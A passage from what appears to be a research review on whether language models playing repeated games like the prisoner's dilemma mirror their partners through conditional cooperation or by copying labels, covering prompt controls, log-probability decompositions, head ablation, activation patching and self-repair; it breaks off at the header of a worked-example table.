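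| New labels in every round | Copying any earlier label | Yes |
| Payoffs that make matching a mistake | Conditional cooperation | Yes |

Unlike the other rows, the last one rules out conditional cooperation, not copying. If the model stops matching its partner when only the payoffs change, neither label copying nor a fixed rule can explain the change.

However, the size of the payoff numbers can also affect play. Han and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the incentives and labels unchanged, so neither conditional cooperation nor label copying predicts any difference. Cooperation rates still shifted substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. A test with new payoffs therefore needs a control prompt that only rescales the old ones. Without it, a reaction to unfamiliar numbers could be mistaken for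 an understanding of the game.

### Pairs of prompts for tests inside the model

Changes to labels and payoffs also help researchers study a model's internal activity. If a researcher exchanges the meanings of J and F in the rules but leaves the record alone, every label that a head could copy stays in the same place, but a partner who last played F has now cooperated instead of defecting. Activity that reflects the label should stay the same, while activity that reflects cooperation should change. Exchanging the letters in both the rules and the record should have the opposite effect, because it changes the labels but not the partner's behaviour.

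The model's moves alone wouldn't reveal this difference, because a copier and a conditional cooperator both answer F with F whether F means defect or cooperate. The conditional cooperator does it to punish defection in the first case and to return cooperation in the second.

Another kind of pair keeps the last token the same and changes the rule. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) used such pairs with activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with the one from another prompt. One prompt followed the pattern ABA and the other ABB, but the example in each ended in the same token, so any effect of patching at that token had to come from the rule. In that study, some attention heads produced similar output whenever the rule was the same, whichever tokens expressed it. For a game, a researcher could write two records that end in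 the same label, one from a player who mirrors its partner and one from a player who does the reverse.

### What the prompts in published studies can separate

Three studies print their prompts in enough detail to derive predictions from them:

| Study | How the record gives the moves | End of the prompt | Last label in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fontana and colleagues | A played "…" and B played "…", then a count of each label | Instruction to answer in a fixed format | "Defect", whatever the moves |
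| Lekeas and Stamatopoulos | You played …, Opponent played … | Request for an answer that names both labels | The label named second |
| Sobotka and colleagues | You played action …, and Player 1 played action …, then the model's payoff | Instruction to answer with one letter only | The partner's last move |

None of these prompts ends with the words that come before the model's moves in the record, so an induction head that requires an exact match can't copy a move from the record at that point. Induction heads could contribute only through a looser match, or after the model has started to write its answer.

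The last label in the prompt also differs between studies. In the prompt used by Sobotka and colleagues, copying it would produce mirroring. In the other two prompts, copying it would produce the same move in every round, whatever the partner did, so a positive mirroring score there needs another explanation.

In Fontana and colleagues' prompt, the model has to give its move in quotation marks. Every label in the record also follows a quotation mark, so both players' moves share a prefix, and a head that matches only the quotation mark could copy either player's moves. The model has to give its move before its reason, so the written reason can't influence the move.

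The sample record that Fontana and colleagues print can't be used to distinguish copying from conditional cooperation. Both players defected in the latest round, and seven of the ten recorded moves are defections, so the model would defect whether it copied its own last move, its partner's last move, the last label or the most frequent label. Tit-for-tat also predicts defection. To tell self-repetition from mirroring, a researcher needs rounds in which the players' last moves differ.

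Removing part of the record can also confound a comparison. In the shuffled-partner condition of *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, the prompt left out the history of play with the current partner. The fixed and shuffled conditions therefore differed both in the text available for copying and in the prospect of meeting the same partner again, and either could explain a difference in cooperation.

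All of these predictions assume that the model answers immediately. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) has the model write out its reasoning before each move and measures the probability of defection after every sentence. When the model reasons first, the most recent labels before its answer may come from that reasoning rather than from the game record.

The same problem arises when a prompt asks for a prediction first. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a game in which both players earn more by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one. Against a partner that alternated between the options, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite. It began to alternate once it had to predict the partner's move before choosing. The best reply in this game is to match the partner's move. GPT-4 may have used its prediction to work out that reply, but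 if the predicted label appeared just before the answer, copying it would have improved GPT-4's play in the same way.

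## Measuring how much a recorded move raises its own probability

A model's move shows only which label it chose, but the probabilities it gave each label also show how much an earlier copy of the chosen label raised that label's probability. Researchers have used such probabilities to measure repetition in several other tasks. Most of this work is on agents, meaning models that choose one action after another, and concerns the agent's own past actions rather than a partner's.

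### Frequent actions

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a task with ten buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own fixed average, which the model can learn only by pressing it. The prompt lists every earlier step as an action and a reward. The researchers generated histories of 2 to 10 steps by pressing buttons at random, repeated the last action up to 100 more times, then computed the probability the model assigned to each button.

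They sorted the model's choices into the most frequent action, the highest-reward action so far, and everything else. An action that was both most frequent and highest-reward counted as highest-reward, so every choice in the "frequent" group was made when the prompt already showed a better action. The model with 2 billion parameters chose the frequent action 96% of the time, and it became more certain as that action was repeated in the prompt. The model with 27 billion parameters chose the frequent action 14% of the time and favoured the highest-reward action instead.

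Reinforcement learning weakened the bias in the 2-billion-parameter model. The training rewarded the model for high payoffs after it had reasoned in writing. When an action was repeated 0 to 10 times, the share of frequent choices fell from 70% to 35%, but it stayed high when the action appeared many more times.

In a game, this bias would work against mirroring when a partner first defects after a run of cooperation, because most labels in the record would still be for cooperation.

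### A recency rule that follows payoffs

Models can also respond to recent payoffs in a way that looks like copying recent moves. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose between options A and B for 100 rounds. After each choice, the model saw what it had earned and what the other option would have paid. Averaged over four tasks, the models chose the option that had paid more in the previous round 78% to 91% of the time, depending on the model and on how the prompt presented the history. People did so 67% of the time.

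The rule depends on payoffs and ignores labels. In one task, either A pays 6 and B pays nothing, or B pays 9 and A pays nothing. If the model chooses A in a round where B pays 9, the rule switches to B, whereas repeating the model's own last label would give A again. The 78% to 91% range is therefore evidence that these models weigh the latest payoffs heavily, and it does not measure label repetition.

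Copying could still have played a part, because the feedback ended with the option the model had not chosen. A model that copied this last label would alternate between A and B. GPT-4o mini nearly did this in a task where A always paid 0 and B usually lost 1 point. But in another task, where A paid 0 and B usually paid 1, the same model chose B 82% of the time, whereas alternation would have given about 50%. A rule of repeating an option after a positive payoff and switching otherwise matched more than 90% of the model's choices in both tasks, so copying the last label isn't needed to explain the choices in either task.

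### A choice model with a separate repetition term

Statistical models of choice can estimate repetition and payoffs together. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, did this for three games in which two players decide, for example, how much to pay into a common fund. The core of their model makes the probability of an action a proportional to

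exp[β × q(a) + b × R(a)]

Here q(a) is the value of action a to the player, given its preferences and the expected later rounds, and β sets how closely choices follow those values. R(a) is 1 if a is the player's own previous action and 0 otherwise. The repetition term b multiplies the odds of the previous action by e^b. If b = 0.7, the player is about twice as likely to repeat its last action as to take another action of equal value.

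Abels and colleagues fitted the model to Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, three current systems with 27 to 31 billion parameters. Fitting preferences and behavioural terms together predicted unseen choices better than assuming optimal play did. However, the main comparisons change several behavioural terms at once, so they don't show how much b contributes.

A researcher could add a similar term for the partner's previous move. Unlike the mirroring score, this term would control for the model's tendency to repeat itself. But it still would not distinguish copying from reciprocity, since a player that likes to return favours beyond what the payoffs justify would also tend to match its partner. Separating the two requires an experiment that changes the text.

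### What a failed tool call does to the next one

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, made such a change for tool calls, which are commands that an agent writes for other software to carry out, such as `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')`. When a call fails, most agent software adds the call and its error message to the prompt and asks the model to continue. The error message gives the model a reason to try something else, but the prompt now also contains the exact words of the failed call.

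The study tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with twelve tools. Gumaan took calls that would have worked and broke each in one way, for example by changing `find_contact` to `find_contacts`, so all six models were tested on failing calls built by the same fixed rules. Gumaan then computed the probability that each model gave to the whole failing call, before and after the failure was recorded in the prompt, rather than letting the models write freely.

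The results are differences in log-probability, measured in nats. An increase of 1 nat multiplies a probability by e, about 2.7. Recording the failure raised the log-probability of the same call by 17.38 nats on average. A call consists of many tokens, so this is about 1.03 nats per token, a factor of 2.8. The average log-probability rose in every model, and at least 90% of the individual calls in each model showed an increase.

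Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. Among these four candidates, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. An agent could also write something outside the four, so 0.54 is not the rate at which it would repeat the call. When Gumaan took the most probable token at every step, the models reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases after the failure and never before it.

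### The copying part and the meaning part

To find out what caused the increase, Gumaan added a condition in which the prompt contained the call followed by a neutral reply, "Call recorded." Let C be the prompt before the attempt and a the failing call. The total change then splits into two parts:

copying part = log P(a | C + call + neutral reply) − log P(a | C)

meaning part = log P(a | C + call + error message) − log P(a | C + call + neutral reply)

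The copying part measures the effect of having the call in the prompt when nothing indicates whether it worked. The meaning part measures what changes when the reply reports a failure. The two parts add up to the total change because the middle condition cancels.

| Model | Failed call's share before | Share after | Copying part (nats) | Meaning part (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 0.14 | 0.88 | 21.69 | 2.23 |
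| SmolLM2 360M | 0.12 | 0.75 | 16.08 | 2.54 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.01 | 0.60 | 9.91 | 4.00 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.01 | 0.30 | 18.25 | 2.78 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 | 0.25 | 9.42 | 3.26 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.05 | 0.48 | 11.67 | 2.24 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.54 | 14.50 | 2.84 |

On average, the wording of the call accounts for 14.50 of the 17.38 nats, or 83%. The meaning part would be negative if the models learned from the error, but it is positive, perhaps because the error message mentions the tool and the argument again. In a second test, Gumaan gave three of the models faulty Python programs with real error output. The effect per token was about the same size, but the meaning part was slightly negative, so the errors themselves made the models slightly less likely to repeat the programs. The 83% applies only to the tool calls.

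Several controls support the split. Gumaan replaced the neutral reply with a false report that the call had succeeded, which raised the average copying part to 16.6 nats, about 96% of the total. The share depends somewhat on the choice of neutral text, but copying makes up most of the total either way. In another control, run on two of the models, the prompt recorded the failure of a similar call instead. The original failing call's log-probability was then 13.71 nats lower than when the prompt contained that call, so most of the increase came from that particular string rather than from the presence of a failure.

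In the same two models, shortening the error message, lengthening it or adding an instruction not to repeat a failed call each changed the log-probability by less than 0.3 nats, with no clear effect in either direction. Moving the failure further back in the prompt lowered the log-probability by only 0.88 nats, so recency explains little of the effect. A second failure of the same call added 3.33 nats, and a second and third together added 4.03. Across all six models, replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

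### Repetition with more than one cause

An agent can also repeat itself when there is nothing to copy. Gumaan ran Qwen2.5 0.5B on 24 tasks. With failed calls left in the prompt as usual, 31% of the model's failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure. Deleting each failed call raised this to 80%. The deletion restored the prompt that had led to the mistake, and the model always took the most probable token, so it gave the same answer to the same prompt.

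In a game, too, a repeated move is evidence of copying only if the earlier move made its label more likely than it would otherwise have been.

Even repetition of text in the prompt seems to have several mechanisms. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, let Pythia 1.4B, an open research model, continue 16,000 short openings of ordinary text, and it fell into a loop in 82% of cases. For each loop, they wrote a second prompt that simply contained the looping passage twice. The model produced the same loop from both prompts, but it gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the start after ordinary text, whereas their probability began low and rose sharply after the bare repetition.

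The attention heads differed too. Mahaut and Franzon translated each head's output into the tokens it favoured and found two heads that promoted the loop in both conditions. A third promoted it after ordinary text but worked against it after the bare repetition, and a fourth promoted it strongly only after the bare repetition. This evidence is correlational, since they didn't switch the heads off. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides causal evidence for another kind of component. In three models, strengthening certain patterns of internal activity increased repetition, and switching them off reduced it.

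In games, therefore, a large copying part doesn't identify the mechanism behind it. A head that increases repetition under one prompt layout may have no effect on it, or reduce it, under another.

### A proposed split for a partner's move

Gumaan's method could be adapted to mirroring. What follows is a proposal with invented numbers, not a published experiment. Suppose J means cooperate and F means defect, and a researcher wants to know why a model plays F after its partner has played F. The rules stay the same in three prompts, which differ only in the record:

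```
Absent:    Round 1: You played J. Form code: none. Partner's move: hidden.
Neutral:   Round 1: You played J. Partner's move: hidden. Form code: F.
Recorded:  Round 1: You played J. Form code: none. Partner's move: F.
```

Each prompt then ends with "Round 2: You played". The F stands at the end of the record in both the neutral and the recorded version, so its distance from the answer is the same. The two parts are:

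copying part = log P(F | neutral) − log P(F | absent)

meaning part = log P(F | recorded) − log P(F | neutral)

Suppose the model gives these probabilities, with J receiving the rest:

| Prompt | P(F) | log P(F) | Log-odds of F against J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.20 | −1.61 | −1.39 |
| Neutral | 0.40 | −0.92 | −0.41 |
| Recorded | 0.80 | −0.22 | 1.39 |

The probability of F doubles at each step, so the copying and meaning parts both equal log 2, about 0.69 nats, and copying appears to explain half of the effect. In log-odds, however, the copying part is 0.98 and the meaning part is 1.79, which puts copying's share at 35%. The two measures disagree because a probability cannot rise above 1, so as F approaches that limit, even a large increase in log-odds adds little to its log-probability. This hardly matters for a long tool call, whose probability is tiny, but it matters a great deal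 for a choice between two letters, so log-odds are the better measure here.

Running the same three prompts with J in place of F connects the split to the mirroring score. Suppose the model cooperates 96% of the time when the record shows that the partner played J and 91% of the time when J is only a form code, and that the rates for F are 20% and 60%. The mirroring score is then 96 − 20 = 76 points, and the letter alone, used as a form code, produces 91 − 60 = 31 of them.

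The remaining 45 points would include effects other than conditional cooperation. An attention head that copies the label after the word "Partner" would raise F only in the recorded prompt, so its effect would count towards the meaning part. So would the effect of a tit-for-tat rule that the model applies regardless of payoffs.

A fourth prompt could describe the defection without its label: "Partner's move: the one that left you with 0 points." If F becomes about as likely here as in the recorded prompt, the model doesn't need a copy of the label in the record. If F stays near 20%, the model either relies on the label or fails to identify which move the sentence describes. Asking it to name the partner's move would help distinguish these two explanations.

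### What could distort the result

A form code may not be neutral. The model might treat the letter as a hint about what to answer, and a hidden move might make it play more cautiously than a missing one would. A researcher could instead report F as the move of a stranger in a different match, which keeps the wording of a game record but may suggest that defecting is normal. Gumaan's use of two reference texts is a sensible precedent for trying several and reporting the range.

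Both labels also appear in the rules, so even the absent prompt contains an F to copy. In Gumaan's study, the second failure added 3.33 nats but the third added only 0.70 more. If labels behave similarly, one more F may have little effect in a prompt that already contains many. The copying part could then be small in a long record even if the model copies strongly from the rules and earlier rounds.

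Model size is a larger uncertainty. Among the three SmolLM2 models, the total effect falls from 23.92 nats at 135 million parameters to 13.91 at 1.7 billion, and the frequency bias that Schmied and colleagues measured also shrinks with size. A line fitted to Gumaan's six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time puts that point anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against relying on it.

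A copier starting from odds of 8 to 1 in favor of cooperation needed a factor of 12 to match Llama 3.3 70B's cooperation rates. With Gumaan's average factor of 2.8 per token, the copier would cooperate roughly 96% of the time after cooperation and 74% after defection, for a mirroring score of 22 points, compared with Llama's 58. This comparison is suggestive at best, because an average over the tokens of a tool call hides large differences between them. Once the first few tokens are in place, the rest may be almost certain anyway.

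The factor could also be too high for a partner's move, since Gumaan measured how an agent repeats its own action. The failed call was in the model's own turn, where an induction head can easily match it, whereas a partner's move usually appears in the user's message. To measure the difference, a researcher could record the same label once as the model's own move and once as the partner's, then compare how much each record raises the label's probability over the absent prompt.

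## Finding the copying heads and switching them off

Measuring probabilities can show that a recorded move makes its own label more likely, but not which parts of the model cause the increase. To identify those parts, a researcher can ablate the suspected copying heads, which means removing their contribution, then run the same game prompts again and measure how far the mirroring score falls.

Finding the copying heads and switching them off requires access to the model's weights. Meta publishes the weights of Llama 3.3 70B, so anyone with enough hardware could run the test on that model, but outside researchers cannot run it on Claude Opus 4.6. Recent ablation studies of induction heads have mostly used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and tasks such as continuing a word list or classifying patterns of letters. Their results show what a test on a game would need and how it could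 mislead.

### The procedure

The test has five steps:

1. Give the model a block of random tokens twice and compute every head's induction score.
2. Choose a set of heads with high scores.
3. Ablate these heads while the model reads the game prompts, and compute the mirroring score from its label probabilities.
4. Do the same with equally many randomly chosen heads, using many different random sets.
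5. Check, under each ablation, that the model still knows the rules and payoffs.

The scores have to come from the version of the model that plays the game, because further training can change them. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The instruction-tuned version had higher induction scores in Gemma, especially in the later layers, lower scores in Llama and Mistral, and nearly the same scores in Qwen.

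No particular score separates induction heads from the rest. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, took the top 2% of heads, which is about 20 of the 1,024 in Llama 2 7B. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more explicit rule for the number of heads K:

K = max[min(K_elbow, K_0.1), K_0.3]

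K_elbow is the rank at which the sorted scores stop falling steeply, and the other two terms count the heads that score above 0.1 and above 0.3. If 12 heads score above 0.1 and 5 score above 0.3, the rule keeps 12 heads when the scores level off after 15, and 5 when they level off after 3. The researcher should fix any cutoff rule before seeing mirroring scores, because it's easy to choose the cutoff that gives the largest drop. A head that finds the partner's label without an exact match may score low on random tokens, so a second set could consist of heads that attend to the partner's moves.

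### What to put in place of a head's output

Ablating a head means replacing its output. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation with the head's average output over many prompts, and resample ablation with the head's output on another prompt. These replacements can change the model's behavior in different ways.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of them on one scale. Take two prompts that differ only in the partner's last move, and let a be an internal activation on the current prompt and a′ its value on the other one. For a replacement value v, the dose is

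dose = 2 × (m − v) ÷ (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′) ÷ 2

A dose of +1 leaves the activation as it was, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 gives the activation the value it has on the other prompt. For an invented example, suppose the activation is 6 when the partner has cooperated and 2 when the partner has defected. On the prompt where the partner cooperated, the methods give these doses:

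| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +1 |
| Mean, if the partner cooperated in three quarters of the prompts | 5 | +0.5 |
| Midpoint of the two prompts | 4 | 0 |
| Value from the prompt where the partner defected | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

Here zero ablation removes the signal that the partner cooperated, but it also pushes the activation well past the value that goes with a defection, which could make the model defect whatever its partner did. Mean ablation errs in the other direction. Both methods give the activation the same value on the two prompts, so it can't directly contribute to a difference between the prompts, but either method may change how often the model cooperates overall. Yin and Steinhardt used mean ablation and checked their results with zeros and with the output of a different head, and the same checks would be sensible for a game.

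### Controls

Removing any part of a network can disturb it, so the drop in the mirroring score means little without a comparison. The usual comparison is to remove random heads, but this can also affect copying. Bajaj and colleagues gave their models 500 common words in random order, then repeated a word from the middle of the list and measured the probability of the word that had followed it. Removing 100 heads with high induction scores lowered this probability in most of the models that had shown a clear tendency to copy. For the control, they drew 100 random heads from outside the 300 with the highest induction scores, so that it would not contain the heads under test. Removing these random heads raised the probability in seven of the eight model versions, perhaps because some of them normally counteract copying.

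The random heads should also come from the same layers as the induction heads. A head in an early layer affects every layer after it, so switching off a set of early heads may do more damage than switching off a set of late ones. The number of random sets matters as well, because it limits how small the p-value can be. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, compared the strongest induction head in each of several small models with 24 random heads, so the smallest possible p-value for each model was 1/25, or 0.04.

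The last control is a set of questions about the game, such as which letter stands for cooperating and whether the model would have earned more in the last round with the other letter. Some of these should have answers that don't appear in the prompt, because a model without its copying heads might fail to repeat a payoff from the rules but still identify the better of two outcomes. The researcher should also add up the probabilities of the two labels. If the sum drops from 99% to 30%, the model is no longer giving a clear answer, and a mirroring score calculated from the remaining 30% is weak evidence of how it plays.

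### Patching a single move

Ablating a head removes everything it does, including work unrelated to the partner. Activation patching can change only what the head carries about one move. The researcher writes two prompts that are identical except for the partner's last move, J for cooperating in one and F for defecting in the other. After the model has read both, it reads the J prompt again with one head's output replaced by its output from the F prompt. The share of the difference that passes through this head is

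share = (log-odds with J − log-odds after patching) ÷ (log-odds with J − log-odds with F)

where all the log-odds are those of answering J instead of F. If they are 2.0 with J, −1.0 with F and 0.8 after patching, the head carries (2.0 − 0.8) ÷ 3.0, or 40%. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) prefers patching to ablation in most situations and recommends a measure of this kind, because the effects of different components mostly add up in logits.

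Putting a head's F output into the J prompt tests whether its normal output is necessary for cooperation. Putting its J output into the F prompt tests whether that output is sufficient to restore cooperation. If either of two heads alone can keep the model cooperating, replacing one head's output in the J prompt changes little, but patching in that head's J output on the F prompt restores cooperation. Testing only for necessity would therefore miss both heads.

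Changing one letter in the record is also a good way to produce the second prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested models with up to 6 billion parameters and found that the choice of method can change the conclusions. It recommends swapping tokens; some other methods seem to put models into states that normal text doesn't produce.

Patching a head between the J and F prompts doesn't show whether it carries a copied label or the information that the partner defected, since both change together. To separate them, the researcher can patch between two prompts with the same record but with the meanings of J and F swapped in the rules. If this patch changes the model's move, the head carries more than a copied label.

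### Separating induction heads from function vector heads

Some heads with high induction scores may matter for another reason. Yin and Steinhardt examined this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, giving every head a function vector score as well as an induction score. To compute the function vector score, they showed the model ten examples of a task with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer revealed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

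Few heads score near the top for both induction and function vectors. In seven of the models, the top 2% for each had no head in common, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores are correlated. In most of the models, the top function vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads were at around the same percentiles for function vectors. Removing the 10% of heads with the highest induction scores is therefore likely to remove many function vector heads too.

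Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this through ablation with exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa. They removed between 1% and 20% of all heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did. When heads that were both induction and function vector heads were left in place, removing the other induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing only the other function vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The larger drop from removing all the induction heads had apparently come mostly from the heads that did both jobs.

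A mirroring test without exclusion could make the same mistake. If one of the removed heads carried the rule "play what the partner last played", removing it would look like evidence for copying. Induction heads may still matter for mirroring despite that result. In many of the 19 tasks, the answer isn't in the prompt, so an induction head has nothing to copy, but the label a mirroring player needs is always there. The same study measured how much better the models predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew.

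### When ablation breaks the model

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) uses tasks in which the labels do appear in the prompt. Each prompt gave Llama 3.1 8B ten short sequences, labelled Foo if they followed a pattern, such as X K X K, and Bar if they didn't. The model then had to label a new sequence. Removing the main induction heads lowered recall, the share of patterned sequences that the model labelled Foo, by 75 to 77 percentage points on three tasks with letters. On two tasks with pairs of words, such as a fruit followed by an animal, recall fell by 53 and 63 points.

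According to the study's text, removing three or more heads causes this collapse. However, its table lists the same losses for removing the top 3% of heads, which is 31 of the model's 1,024, and the figure in its conclusion is also 3%, so it is unclear whether removing three heads is enough.

The same ablation improved the model's recognition of sequences without a pattern by 3 to 38 points, so part of the change was a shift towards the answer Bar. An ablation could also shift a model playing a game towards one label, which would bring its mirroring score close to zero even if the removed heads had no connection with the partner's moves.

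When Doan and colleagues removed more heads, the improvement on the letter tasks faded, and they found that the model's output had broken down. Qwen2.5 7B degraded more smoothly. In longer texts, removing the top 3% of induction heads sharply reduced repetition. Removing larger fractions brought some of it back, and removing random heads also reduced it somewhat. A researcher should therefore start with a few heads and increase the number gradually, repeating the questions about the game each time.

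Repetition neurons were involved as well as heads. Removing 250 of them from the last fifth of the layers lowered recall by 38 to 68 points, and removing them together with the induction heads lowered it by more than 90 points on three of the five tasks. Removing repetition neurons from the middle layers made the model repeat itself less in longer texts but lowered recall by at most 7 points in the ten-example tests. Switching off the middle-layer neurons might therefore reduce copying in a game while doing less damage to everything else.

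### Models that had little reason to learn copying

Ablation removes copying from a model that has already learned to rely on it. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, instead trained models in a way that rewarded copying less. Their method, HAPAX, uses ordinary text but gives no training signal for a token that followed the same preceding token earlier in the text. This excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens. They trained a second model with a billion parameters on the same text in the usual way.

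HAPAX greatly weakened copying. By the end of training, the model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached an induction score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. The smaller number of training tokens doesn't explain the weaker copying. After 5,000 steps, a control model with equally many tokens excluded at random repeated sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

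The HAPAX model mostly kept the ability to learn from examples. On 34 tasks that require a new answer, such as naming a country's capital after examples with other countries, it averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. In some tasks, though, the right answer also appears among the examples. When the researchers chose examples that didn't contain it, the HAPAX model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model only 15.1%.

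The effect was largest in three tasks about whole sentences, where the ordinary model's score fell from 39.2% to 4.7%. Much of its apparent skill there depended on having the right answer in the prompt. A game record is an extreme case, because it contains only two answers and usually repeats both many times.

Pairs of models like these would be worth testing for mirroring. Function vector heads still developed under HAPAX and still mattered for the tasks, so a HAPAX model could in principle continue a mirroring rule. If the ordinary model mirrored its partner and the HAPAX model didn't, that would suggest that copying explains the mirroring. If both mirrored to a similar degree, that would suggest that mirroring doesn't depend much on induction heads.

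The models have about 20% accuracy on simple tasks and may not understand a payoff table, so they would have to pass the questions about the game before such a test. HAPAX also doesn't prevent every kind of copying. It still trains the model to predict a repeated token when the token before it differs from the first time, so a head that finds the partner's latest label by its position in the sentence could still develop.

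The most serious problem is that HAPAX may discourage repetition instead of merely not rewarding it. When a token recurs, the model is trained to predict the next token only if that token has not followed it before. Of the ten heads with the highest induction scores in the HAPAX model, six lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model. A HAPAX model that failed to mirror might therefore be avoiding the labels in the record. A researcher could check this by testing whether the model chooses the opposite of a recorded label more often than it would with no record.

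### Long records, other components and spare heads

The length of the record can affect the result. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablation with exclusion in models with about 3 billion parameters and measured the damage at each position in texts of 4,096 tokens. The damage from removing function vector heads soon levelled off, but the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. Induction heads became the more important kind late in the text in two models that reuse layers or build new ones from copies of old ones, but not in the standard model. A test on a three-round record could therefore miss copying that matters after 100 rounds, so it makes sense to test several lengths.

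Components other than attention heads may also be important for copying. Saldaña Ulloa removed either the top induction head or the whole MLP in the same layer. The MLP is the part of the layer that processes each position separately. In Pythia 70M, removing the MLP reduced a copying score by 2.16, and removing the head reduced it by 1.41. This shows that an MLP can be as necessary for copying as the head is, but it doesn't prove that the MLP does the copying, since an entire MLP is a far larger part of the network than one head.

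In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) grouped the heads of GPT-2 Small by how strongly their weights connect them. Removing one group eliminated 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from the prompt. The group contained all five induction heads, but also two of the three name mover heads, so the result doesn't show what the induction heads do alone. Removing such a group would be a good way to test whether mirroring involves any kind of copying.

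The number of induction heads is a poor measure of how well a model copies. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) added a component that predicts the next token by pointing at an earlier position in the text. Models with 1.7 billion parameters and this component were better at copying than ordinary models, even though they had only 4 induction heads in a test with short sequences and ordinary models had 13 to 15. Ordinary models lack this component, but they have name mover heads and other mechanisms that can repeat a label.

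A model can also have strong induction heads but depend little on them. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed short repeated sequences into the training text of models with up to a billion parameters. This increased the activity of induction heads but didn't consistently improve learning from examples. When they removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, performance fell most, in relative terms, in the models trained only on natural text. Training on the repeated sequences seems to have spread copying over more heads, so removing a few did less damage.

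### Self-repair

Even a head that the model does use may seem unimportant after ablation, because other components can make up for its loss. This is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed it when they removed one attention layer and another layer compensated. A head's own output adds a certain amount to the logit of a token, and without self-repair, removing the head should lower the logit by the same amount. The difference measures the repair:

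self-repair = direct contribution of the head − actual fall in the logit

If a head adds 2.0 to the logit of F and removing it lowers the logit by only 1.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.8, or 40%. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for single heads in Pythia 1B over a million tokens. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete.

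One explanation is that backup heads take over. Another is that copy suppression weakens, as McDougall and colleagues found when they removed GPT-2 Small's name mover heads.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation in general works like this. They tested four instruction-tuned models that had to judge whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. They then changed the signal from these neurons step by step and measured how other components contributed to the answer. For most of them, a straight line described the result:

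contribution = baseline + slope × dose

For example, a component with a baseline of 0.1 and a slope of −0.5 contributes −0.4 in the intact model, where the dose is +1, so it works against the main signal. When the signal is removed, the dose is 0 and the component contributes +0.1. It is following the same line in both cases, although the rise of 0.5 looks like a backup switching on. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues selected the components for their effect on words related to truth, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

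Whichever explanation is right, researchers can look for the compensating heads by removing the main ones first and then testing the rest. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) takes this approach with eight known backup heads in GPT-2 Small, ranking heads by the effect of removing each one. In the intact model, the ranking put a backup head above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, compared with 94% once the main heads were removed. A mirroring test could remove the induction heads, find the heads whose influence on the label has grown, and remove those too.

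### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A model has 1,024 heads, and J stands for cooperating. A researcher removes the 20 heads with the highest induction scores, excluding the top function vector heads, and compares the result with the average from removing each of 100 random sets of 20 heads from the same layers. Each question about the rules and payoffs has two possible answers, so guessing would get 50% right.

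| Condition | Cooperates after J | Cooperates after F | Mirroring score | Rule questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
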